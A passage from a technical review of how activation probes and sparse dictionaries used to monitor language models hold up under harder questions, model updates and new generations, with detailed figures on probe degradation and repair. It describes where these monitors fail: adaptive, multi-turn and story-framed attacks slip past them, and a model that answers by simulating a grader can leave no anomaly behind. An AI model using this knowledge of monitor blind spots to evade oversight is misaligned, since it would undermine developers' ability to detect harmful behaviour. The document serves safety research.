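The new design did not eliminate errors under other shifts. The same rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several conversational turns, even though its training included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to classify prompts, missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks, respectively. Google deployed probes informed by this work, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of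 attackers who adapt to the defence.

### What "hard" meant

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the probes faced different kinds of change. A harmful request is no harder to understand in a long prompt than in a short one. The only difficulty was combining the probe's many scores, and a better way of combining them largely solved it. That result is therefore little evidence of how probes perform on intellectually harder questions.

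BigCodeBench was harder for the models, judging by pass rates. About 80% of gpt-oss-20b's programs passed on LiveCodeBench and 46% on BigCodeBench. But the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of tasks, and many programmers would probably find LiveCodeBench's algorithmic puzzles harder than the library calls in BigCodeBench. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliar material.

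GPQA-Diamond comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "hard", since its questions require graduate training and the models needed their written reasoning to answer them. But the questions had the same form as MMLU's, and the property being probed was still the choice among four options. A probe that had learned how the model represents "option B" on MMLU therefore had a good chance of finding the same representation on GPQA-Diamond.

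Mallen and colleagues varied difficulty while keeping the task fixed. They measured difficulty by the size of the numbers for arithmetic, a city's population for geography, and the errors of small language models for several other tasks. Population did not predict whether the models answered correctly. The researchers also warned against using the models' accuracy to judge what people find hard.

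A probe therefore keeps working only if what it learned still holds in the new setting. If it reads the property itself, it can work on harder questions as long as the model represents the property in the same way. If it reads a correlate, it works only while the correlate still predicts the property. The difficulty of a programming problem is a useful correlate on both benchmarks, but relying on it could mislead a developer about the next model, which may solve many of the problems this one failed. Both kinds of probe can be highly accurate on the training questions, so researchers have to find examples where the correlate doesn't predict the property to tell them apart.

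### Questions that nobody can mark

Such examples need correct labels, which are unavailable for questions that a model can answer but no grader can. Mallen and colleagues simulated this situation with quirky models by withholding known answers from the probe. They could check whether a sum was right, but they trained the probe only on easy questions that the model answered truthfully. They then used the withheld answers to score the probe on hard questions that the model answered falsely.

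Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, also planted a known answer in a model, so they could check what they recovered. They trained the model to describe a secret word without ever stating it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internals.

Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of imitation leaves out an important possibility. Their models computed the truth for Alice and departed from it for Bob, so the probe could learn from the training examples how the model represents the truth. A real model might instead use one mechanism for every question, such as working out which answer a grader would approve. A probe that learned to read that mechanism would fail in the same way as a human simulator, and there would be no change of behaviour, like the switch from Alice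 to Bob, for an anomaly detector to flag.

Automatic checks can provide labels for some questions that people can't judge. For example, researchers could use a test suite to label programs that are too complicated for people to assess, then try probes on them. But the tests cover only what someone thought to specify. If a program passes them but has a flaw that only the model has represented, the program will be wrongly labeled as correct, and a probe that reports the flaw will be scored as wrong.

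## Probes left unchanged after the model is updated

The easy-to-hard experiments changed the questions but not the model. Updating the model changes its activations even for the same prompt. A simple calculation shows how far the activations can shift before a frozen probe becomes unreliable.

Suppose harmful prompts lie around +1 along some direction and harmless prompts around −1, both with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The probe reads each prompt's position along this direction and raises an alarm above zero. An update then rotates the direction by an angle θ. Along the old direction, the two groups now centre on cos θ and −cos θ, while the scatter stays the same. The gap between a random harmful score and a random harmless one therefore averages 2 cos θ, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. This gives

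AUC = Φ(2 cos θ / 0.71),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Rotation | AUC, frozen probe | AUC, refitted probe | Harmless prompts that the frozen probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 0.998 | 2% |
| 30° | 0.993 | 0.998 | 4% |
| 60° | 0.92 | 0.998 | 16% |
| 80° | 0.69 | 0.998 | 36% |

A 30° rotation leaves the frozen probe with 87% of the distance between the groups and barely lowers its AUC. At 60°, half of the distance is gone and the AUC is 0.92. That could still pass for a good probe, but it now flags about one harmless prompt in six instead of one in 44.

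False alarms can also rise while AUC stays the same, as in the earlier offset example. Here, adding 1 to every score would make the probe flag half of the harmless prompts.

### Frozen probes after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan measured how often real updates cause such losses in two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan used four sets of probes, called monitors, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. The refusal monitor used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person.

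Duan trained each probe at six layers and on five random subsets of the training data, then applied it unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The LoRA updates trained the models to follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests, or remove personal data from text. Some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subset. A "large drop" is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

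| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
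| LoRA on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from what the model learned rather than how the developer serves it. QLoRA did the most damage, although quantization alone did very little. Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs and mostly preserves its activations as well, while fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs.

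The property being monitored mattered as much as the update. Large drops occurred in 57% of combinations for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These figures include quantization, which caused only 16 large drops across all four properties, so the personal-data probes must have had large drops in at least 82% of the fine-tuning combinations.

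Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to handle personal data differently, which may have shifted the representation the probe used. But training a model to refuse left the refusal probes comparatively stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it. Duan also suggests that personal data is a narrow property. It may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and fine-tuning may shift those directions more easily than the direction for a broad property such as harm.

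AUC understates some of the losses. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. This monitor used synthetic prompts, so the exact figures may not carry over to real traffic. But a monitor that reads millions of harmless prompts needs a low false-alarm rate, and at such a rate a small change in ranking can greatly change the share of cases it catches.

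To separate drift from loss of information, Duan trained new probes for 42 combinations of model, monitor and update. The new probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so drift caused most of the drop.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Checking every probe after every update takes time and labelled examples. Duan therefore trained a model to predict a probe's loss in AUC from facts available before testing the updated model. These included the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes lay in the original activations.

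A lookup table that stores the average loss for each kind of update, such as LoRA updates at layer 12, is already a good predictor. To show that the trained predictor adds something, Duan withheld a whole family of updates and had both methods rank the withheld combinations by expected loss. On a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect order and about 0 is a random one, the trained predictor scored 0.72 and the best lookup table 0.58.

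When Duan withheld a whole model instead, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.67 and 0.64. The study included only two models, so the predictor had just one to learn from. This test is the closest to a developer's position when a new model arrives.

In the study, rechecking only the 30% of probes with the highest predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives Duan compared. But a low predicted risk doesn't show that a probe still works, and Duan recommends using the predictor only to order the checks.

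### Repair without labels

Refitting a probe normally requires labels. Duan found a way to repair stale probes without them, as long as the developer can still run the old model. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and uses the paired activations to fit a map *A* that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. For an activation *h′* from the updated model, the developer then applies the frozen probe to *Ah′*. In the worked example, *A* would rotate the new activations back by θ.

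Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations. In 105, the probe had lost too little to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. To count as repaired, a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70, but the results were much better. The personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. A random rotation, or a map fitted to mismatched pairs, made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from a real correspondence between the two versions of the model.

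The method corrects only drift. If the new model has learned a distinction that the old one didn't make, the map has no old equivalent to translate it into. Duan also scored the repairs by AUC, which doesn't show whether they made the old alarm threshold right again.

### Probes that survived distillation

Duan's results suggest that a heavier update would be worse for a frozen probe, but Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found otherwise. The study started with four base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Each had two successors, the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model R1.

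Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model to separate the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied it unchanged to both successors. The test prompts were always of a type absent from the probe's training data. To measure rotation, Tsatsos drew a line from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one in each model and calculated the angle between the two lines.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC |
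|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

None of these changes is close to a large drop, and the angle doesn't predict them. The worked example partly explains this, because rotations of up to 35° barely lower AUC. The frozen probes did even better than the example predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models when a rotation of 30° to 35° should have left 82% to 86%. A probe's weights don't point exactly along the line between the class averages, so that line can turn partly in directions the probe ignores. The successors were also slightly easier to separate than their base models, which offset some of the loss.

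Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts that are either toxic or merely sound harmful. AUC again changed little, by between −0.015 and +0.053, but a developer who checked only AUC would have missed a rise in false alarms. With the alarm threshold unchanged, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

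### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because of which properties they tested. Their results on XSTest, which both used, are fairly close, since Duan's refusal monitor had large drops in only 8% of combinations. Duan's high overall rate came mainly from personal data and harmful requests, which Duan tested with other datasets.

But XSTest probes can fail too. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ordinary XSTest probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 of AUC after two Qwen models learned to refuse from just 256 or 512 examples. DeepSeek's distillation used more than a thousand times as many examples and harmed the probes less, so the amount of training doesn't reliably predict the damage either.

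The studies also summarise their results differently. Duan counts how many individual combinations pass a threshold, while Tsatsos averages over eight groups of prompts, which can hide failures in individual groups. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer, the probe carried over to the distilled Llama model lost 0.125 of AUC on prompts about historical events, but only 0.019 on average. Duan read six layers regardless of how good they were, while Tsatsos's main analysis used a layer that worked well on the training prompts. Choosing the layer this way probably matters little, because a similar probe's average loss was no more than 0.030 at any layer.

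The probes also read from different places in the prompt. Tsatsos fed in the bare prompt and averaged the activations over its last eight tokens, all part of the user's text. Duan wrapped the prompt in a chat format and read the activations at the final token, just before the model starts its answer. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers, so it may change activations more there than within the user's text.

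### Reading the text or reading the answer

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their finished assistant versions. The models read German texts and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. Laubrock trained probes for authorship on one version of a model and tested them on the other, comparing probes on activations averaged over the text with probes on the activation at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms.

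Laubrock measured accuracy by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the two classes' average scores. In the worked example, d′ is 4 before the update and 2 after a 60° rotation. Over the text, moving a probe to the other version reduced d′ by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position, the reduction grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

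The near-perfect transfer over the text is less impressive than it looks. Most probes for textbook summaries and newspaper articles had the maximum score for separating the two classes, so they could have got worse without the score falling. Short chat messages were a harder test, but the largest loss on them was still only 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each version's activations using that version's own averages, which removes any offset. The result therefore applies to the probe's direction and does not show whether its threshold would still be right.

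Refitting didn't always restore the old accuracy at the last position. In four of the six model families, a probe trained on the fine-tuned assistant separated at least one set of texts less well than one trained on the base model. Fine-tuning had apparently removed some of the information at that position, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Another experiment helps explain why the two positions differ. Laubrock ran the same prompt through two versions of Apertus, an open model, from before and after its first stage of assistant training. Halfway up the network, Laubrock copied activations from one version into the other and observed how the answers changed. The base version's answers only weakly distinguished human from AI textbook summaries, with a d′ of 0.43. Replacing its activations for the text with the trained version's left d′ at 0.43. Replacing those for the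 question and answer cue that followed the text lowered d′ to −0.42, meaning the model tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. At this depth, training had left the model's representation of the text unchanged but had changed how the model used it to answer the question.

The separation between the two positions isn't complete, because the activations for the text carried part of the difference in lower layers of Apertus. But it suggests that if a property belongs to the input, such as whether a request is harmful, a probe that reads the user's text will probably need refitting less often than one that reads the start of the answer. Reading the user's text wouldn't work for a property of the model's own response, which may not exist until the answer begins. In a small comparison, Duan found that probes on the response lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the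 prompt.

Position doesn't explain everything either. Duan's refusal probes read the same final token as the personal-data probes and were far more stable.

A probe can also be stable because it relies on little more than the words in the input. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that counted words separated the chat messages better than the probes did, and so did a probe on the input before the network had processed it. Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt. On XSTest the probes' AUC was higher by at least 0.15, but on OR-Bench the advantage was as small as 0.03 in one case. Like the human simulator in the 2021 report, a probe that needs only the inputs will tend to keep working after an update. The personal-data probes, which went stale most often, may be at least as informative about the model as the stable ones.

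### Describing a prompt by its distance from examples

All of these probes require the new model to have the same number of layers and activations of the same length. Relative representations remove this requirement. Researchers give the probe the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, instead of the activation itself.

Suppose each of a model's activations has two numbers, so it points in some direction in a plane. Three prompts serve as anchors. A request for bomb instructions points at 0°, a chemistry question at 90° and a pancake recipe at 180°. A new prompt points at 30°, and its coordinates are its angles to the three anchors, (30, 60, 150). If a new model rotates everything by 60°, the anchors point at 60°, 150° and 240°, and the prompt at 90°. Its coordinates are still (30, 60, 150), so a probe fitted to the old model's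 coordinates receives the same input. A model with 8,000 numbers per activation would also give three angles. The coordinates change if the new model places the prompts differently relative to each other, for instance by moving the new prompt closer to the chemistry question.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* used 300 or 600 anchors and joined the activations from every layer before measuring the angles, which avoided having to match layers between models. A developer runs the anchors through the new model once and needs no labels from it. When several older models are available, the developer can test each one's probe on the others and carry over the most reliable probe.

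These are the AUC scores of anchored probes trained on the model they read, and of probes carried over from another model.

| Task | Trained on the same model | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (two options) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (two options) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Solution will be correct, MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

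For comparison, ordinary probes were also moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length. They did no better than chance on the new model, while the anchored probes transferred well. Separately trained models use different coordinates but often arrange examples in similar ways.

TruthfulQA is the exception. Models often answer its questions with common misconceptions, and those in this study chose the right option only 69% of the time. A probe that only detected which option a model had chosen would therefore get an AUC of about 0.69, close to the transferred truth probes' 0.73. Probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.98. Perhaps the truth probes mostly tracked the answer the model was going to give, which is correct much more often on MMLU. Consistent with this, the researchers found that transfer was weakest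 for models that often answered wrongly.

They also tested anchored probes on the refusal fine-tuning that had damaged ordinary XSTest probes. These are the average AUC losses across the fine-tuning runs.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |
| Anchored, one layer at a time | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |

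The anchored probes with joined layers degraded much less, but probably not for the reason in the bomb-and-pancake example. These runs kept the anchors' activations from before the update. If the update had been a pure rotation, the angles between new prompts and old anchors would have changed and the probe would have failed. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model should then have helped, but for the joined probes it made little difference or hurt. On the 7B model, anchored probes that read one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes in most runs. The benefit may therefore come largely from joining the layers, which dilutes a change at any single layer.

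### From light updates to a new generation

Almost all of these models have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the updates are light changes to one network. Distillation, the heaviest update, taught the models to reason at length, but their base models could already distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. None of the updates had to introduce the property that the probe detects. The experiments are therefore good evidence about drift, but they can't show what happens to a frozen probe when a model learns a new concept or reorganises an old one.

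They also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers instead of giving it text to imitate. Tsatsos tried four models trained this way but excluded them because their activations were almost identical to those of the base models. A longer training run that greatly improved a model might change its activations much more.

The closest test of a jump in capability compares two Llama models, with 1 and 70 billion parameters. When applied to the large model, an anchored probe trained on the small one identified the right MMLU answer with an AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the large model itself. A probe trained and tested on the small model reached only 0.682. This is encouraging, since it suggests that a weaker model can supply a usable probe for a stronger one. But the two models belong to the same family, and the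 questions were multiple-choice trivia with known answers.

Probes transferred less reliably to a different model family. The researchers trained anchored probes on four models to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, then transferred one to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its AUC was 0.524, hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787, so the model's representations did contain the information. Nothing in the transfer procedure indicated the failure. The researchers discovered it by labelling GPT-OSS's own solutions, which a portable probe is supposed to make unnecessary.

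## Sparse dictionaries across training stages and model sizes

A more capable model may form concepts that nobody has thought to build a probe for. A sparse dictionary might still find them, because it learns its features without labels. How well this works depends on how engineers train the dictionary and on what happens to those features when the target model changes.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

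A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, and the decoder turns *z* into an approximation *ĥ* of the original activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form as

*z* = ReLU(*W*enc(*h* − *b*pre) + *b*enc)

*ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*pre.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the *b* terms are learned offsets, and each column of *W*dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

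‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …).

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature strengths to zero but also makes the rest smaller than they should be. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this shrinkage with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training then only minimises the reconstruction loss.

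Both versions learn features that reduce the average error on the training text, whether or not those features mean anything. A concept that rarely occurs in that text may therefore have no feature.

### How a missing concept disappears

Suppose each activation consists of three numbers and a dictionary has two features, "harbour" along (1, 0, 0) and "night" along (0, 1, 0). After more training, the model represents a new concept along (0, 0, 1). An input that involves a harbour and the new concept produces the activation (2, 0, 3). The dictionary decodes this as "harbour, strength 2" and leaves (0, 0, 3) as error. Someone reading the list of active features sees a correct entry and no sign that the new concept is missing.

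If the new concept lies along (0.6, 0, 0.8) instead, an input that involves only this concept, at strength 3, produces (1.8, 0, 2.4). The dictionary then assigns harbour a strength of 1.8, although the input doesn't involve a harbour.

A rise in reconstruction error is an unreliable sign that a dictionary is missing new concepts, because every large dictionary leaves some error and a concept that occurs in one token out of a million barely changes the average. The usual score, the share of variance explained, can also hide large errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that one direction often carries nearly all the variance in a model's middle layers, because a few activation values are enormous. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score whatever else it misses. The paper's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained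 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the direction carries a share *w* of the variance, the score understates the error outside it by a factor of about 1/(1 − *w*), which was roughly 890 in this case.

### Moving a dictionary from a base model to its chat version

Training a large dictionary takes far more data than training a probe, so developers would save a lot of training if a dictionary for a base model also worked on the chat model made from it. There is some reason to think it could. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 in which directions that affect a model's behaviour stayed stable through fine-tuning, as well as evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the base model already has.

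But rotation harms a dictionary more than it harms a probe. If a feature's direction turns by an angle θ, the old direction captures only cos θ of the feature's length and leaves sin²θ of its variance unexplained. A 30° turn lowered the AUC of the probe in the earlier worked example by only 0.005, but it leaves 25% of a feature's variance unexplained, and a 60° turn leaves 75%. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the line between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 30° to 35°. A dictionary feature that turned as far would leave 25% to 33% of its variance unexplained.

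Other features in the dictionary may account for part of this remainder. That improves the reconstruction but adds features to the list for concepts that aren't there. A good reconstruction score on the chat model is therefore weak evidence that the old names still apply.

Training a new dictionary on the chat model solves the drift but makes the two dictionaries hard to compare. The new dictionary has its own feature order and directions, so feature 812 in one has no particular connection to feature 812 in the other. Researchers who want to know which concepts the update added need a way to match features between the two.

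### One dictionary for several models

The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the matching step by fitting one dictionary to several models at once. For each input, its encoder combines the activations from all the models into a single list of strengths *z*. Each model *m* has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared list:

*ĥ*ₘ = *W*ₘ *z* + *b*ₘ.

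A feature therefore has one strength for each input but a separate direction in each model. If an update changes how the model represents a concept, the concept's two directions differ, but it keeps the same entry in the list.

The length of a feature's direction shows how much each model uses it. Minder and colleagues compare a base and a chat model with the score

½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / larger length].

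A feature with length 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model scores 1 and counts as new. If the lengths are reversed, it scores 0 and counts as lost. If the lengths are 2 in the chat model and 1.8 in the base model, it scores 0.55 and counts as shared. The researchers classed features scoring 0.9 to 1 as new, 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and 0 to 0.1 as lost.

A crosscoder compares models that already exist, so a developer has to retrain it, at least in part, for each new model. Training requires activations from every model on the same text, and the memory and computation required grow in proportion to the number of models.

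### When concepts form during pretraining

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, through training. For each model, they took 32 snapshots, from the untrained network to step 143,000, and learned dictionaries of middle-layer features shared across the snapshots. Their largest dictionary for the small model had 98,304 features, and the one for the large model had 32,768. The shared dictionaries reconstructed each snapshot about as well as separate autoencoders did.

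Some features were present before training, when the network's weights were random. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at different times. Before step 1,000, the models had mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow each other, and their prediction error had come close to the lowest that these statistics alone allow. The researchers conclude that training has a statistical phase followed by a phase in which features form.

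*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* also reports that simpler features tended to appear first. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 features for complexity, and the ratings correlated weakly (0.31) with the step at which each feature peaked, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. A dictionary fitted early would miss many complex features, but complexity alone would not reliably predict which features it missed.

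Once formed, features tended to last. In the small model, most were present in over 60% of the 32 snapshots. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, which could appear in at most 21 snapshots (66%) because the other 11 come before that step.

The features' directions were less stable. Around training step 1,000, most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. A dictionary frozen before that point would have been nearly useless after it, even for concepts that survived. Later rotation was gradual, and the final directions still resembled those just after the turn. Developers usually fit dictionaries to finished models, so the gradual rotation is the better guide to what a later update might do.

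A model can also keep an ability while the features that support it change. Ge and colleagues studied how the small model predicts "are" in "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first. Three others, which detect phrases like "near the desk" or their endings, were then each the largest contributor at different points in training. Someone who tracked only one of these three could have mistaken its decline for a loss of the ability.

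Decoder length is an indirect measure of whether a concept is present, so the researchers checked it with probes. For each feature at each snapshot, they trained a linear probe to predict when the feature was active. The longer a feature's decoder direction, the lower the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured only the overall shape of the activations, without a dictionary. They also found distinct phases in the pretraining of Pythia and another model family, OLMo, but they counted three.

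Crosscoders work less well when the training snapshots are further apart. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), replacing activations with their reconstructions usually raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.2. For snapshots separated by much more training, the increase was about 0.35, and more of the dictionary's features never activated. The same study found that features kept changing from detectors of particular tokens into detectors of more abstract concepts after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. A developer who refits a dictionary only when benchmark scores rise could miss these changes.

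### Concepts that only look new

A crosscoder can also classify an old concept as new. Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the ordinary sparsity penalty causes this.

The first, which they call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that the base model represents weakly. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. For simplicity, suppose also that the feature's shared strength is fixed at 1 and λ is 0.8. The base decoder's length *d* then minimises (0.4 − *d*)² + 0.8*d*, which gives zero. Replacing 0.4 with 2 gives a length of 1.6 for the chat decoder. The concept therefore appears in the crosscoder as new, although fine-tuning only strengthened an existing one.

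In latent decoupling, the crosscoder rebuilds the same concept from different features in the two models. In the simplest case, two duplicate features, one for each model, take the place of a single shared feature. At strength *z*, a shared feature with length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2*z*. Two separate features, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, also have a total penalty of 2*z*. The training loss is the same either way, so one unchanged concept can appear as both a lost feature and a new one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which both features had exactly the same direction.

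To detect these errors, they found the scale at which each supposedly new feature's chat direction best fitted the base model's activations, then compared it with the best scale for the chat model. If the scales are 0.9 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, the base model already had the concept. They could distinguish decoupling from shrinkage by applying the same test separately to the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error.

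The researchers trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the ordinary penalty, 3,176 features appeared to be new, but most of them failed the test. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, had almost none of these errors. BatchTopK removes the direct penalty on length. It also limits how many features can be kept, and a duplicate pair takes up two places where a shared feature would take up one.

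The BatchTopK features also explained more of the change in behaviour. Minder and colleagues added selected features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over tokens two to ten of the answer, the half of the features with the highest novelty scores closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed 6%. Under the ordinary penalty, the highest-scoring features did no better than the others. Many of the BatchTopK features had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false, a question about the model's own feelings, or particular reasons to refuse.

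Even the corrected crosscoder missed much of what fine-tuning had changed. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as its features did. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to activate on different inputs. This matters for a decoder because only a new concept needs a new entry.

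### How many features a larger model needs

A more capable model may have more concepts than the old dictionary has features. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With 32 active features per token, dictionaries for larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly than it did for smaller models.

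For GPT-4, they fitted a formula that relates the error to the number of features *n* and the number of active features *k*. When *k* is 32, it reduces to roughly

error = 1.49 × *n*^(−0.163) + 0.20,

where an error of 1 is what the dictionary would get by always predicting the average activation. These are the values the formula gives for three dictionary sizes. The last is far beyond any dictionary they trained.

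| Features | Error that more features could remove | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 17 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Halving the removable part of the error takes about 71 times as many features. The rest is a floor that remains however large the dictionary is, although it falls somewhat if more features can be active at once. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor could come from noise or from structure that a sparse list of directions cannot express. A decoder loses nothing by missing noise, but if the floor comes from structure, some of what the model represents may be beyond any such dictionary. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues established the scaling law at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, so the floor may differ elsewhere.

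Their largest dictionary had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. About 7% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated over a long stretch of text. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% as much compute as GPT-4. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from this replacement with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. The first measure is more useful here because it shows how much capability depends on what the dictionary leaves out.

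The number of features in a dictionary can also be misleading, because some may never activate. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in an earlier Anthropic dictionary were alive. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet may therefore include many dead ones.

Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of features, so ten times as many features would need about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each token would also pass through ten times as many features, so training would take about 45 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues thought designs that use only part of the dictionary for each token could greatly reduce this.

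GPT-4 dates from 2023, and more recent measurements come mostly from much smaller models. With 64 active features, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries failed to explain 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. These dictionaries had only four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, so larger ones would probably do better. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) extends the scaling laws to cover activation diversity as well as dictionary width, on the grounds that a dictionary learns less and less from repeated data.

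### Adjusting a dictionary with 2,000 activations

Retraining may be unnecessary if the existing features only need new directions. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts a dictionary to unfamiliar text using about 2,048 unlabelled activations. The method first finds the directions along which the new activations are largest and rotates the dictionary into the space they span, changing it as little as possible. It then adjusts the individual feature directions so that the reconstruction fits the new activations. Both steps have exact solutions, so no gradual training is needed. The method took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2, compared with about 39 minutes for retraining on 100 million tokens, and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, compared with about 4 hours.

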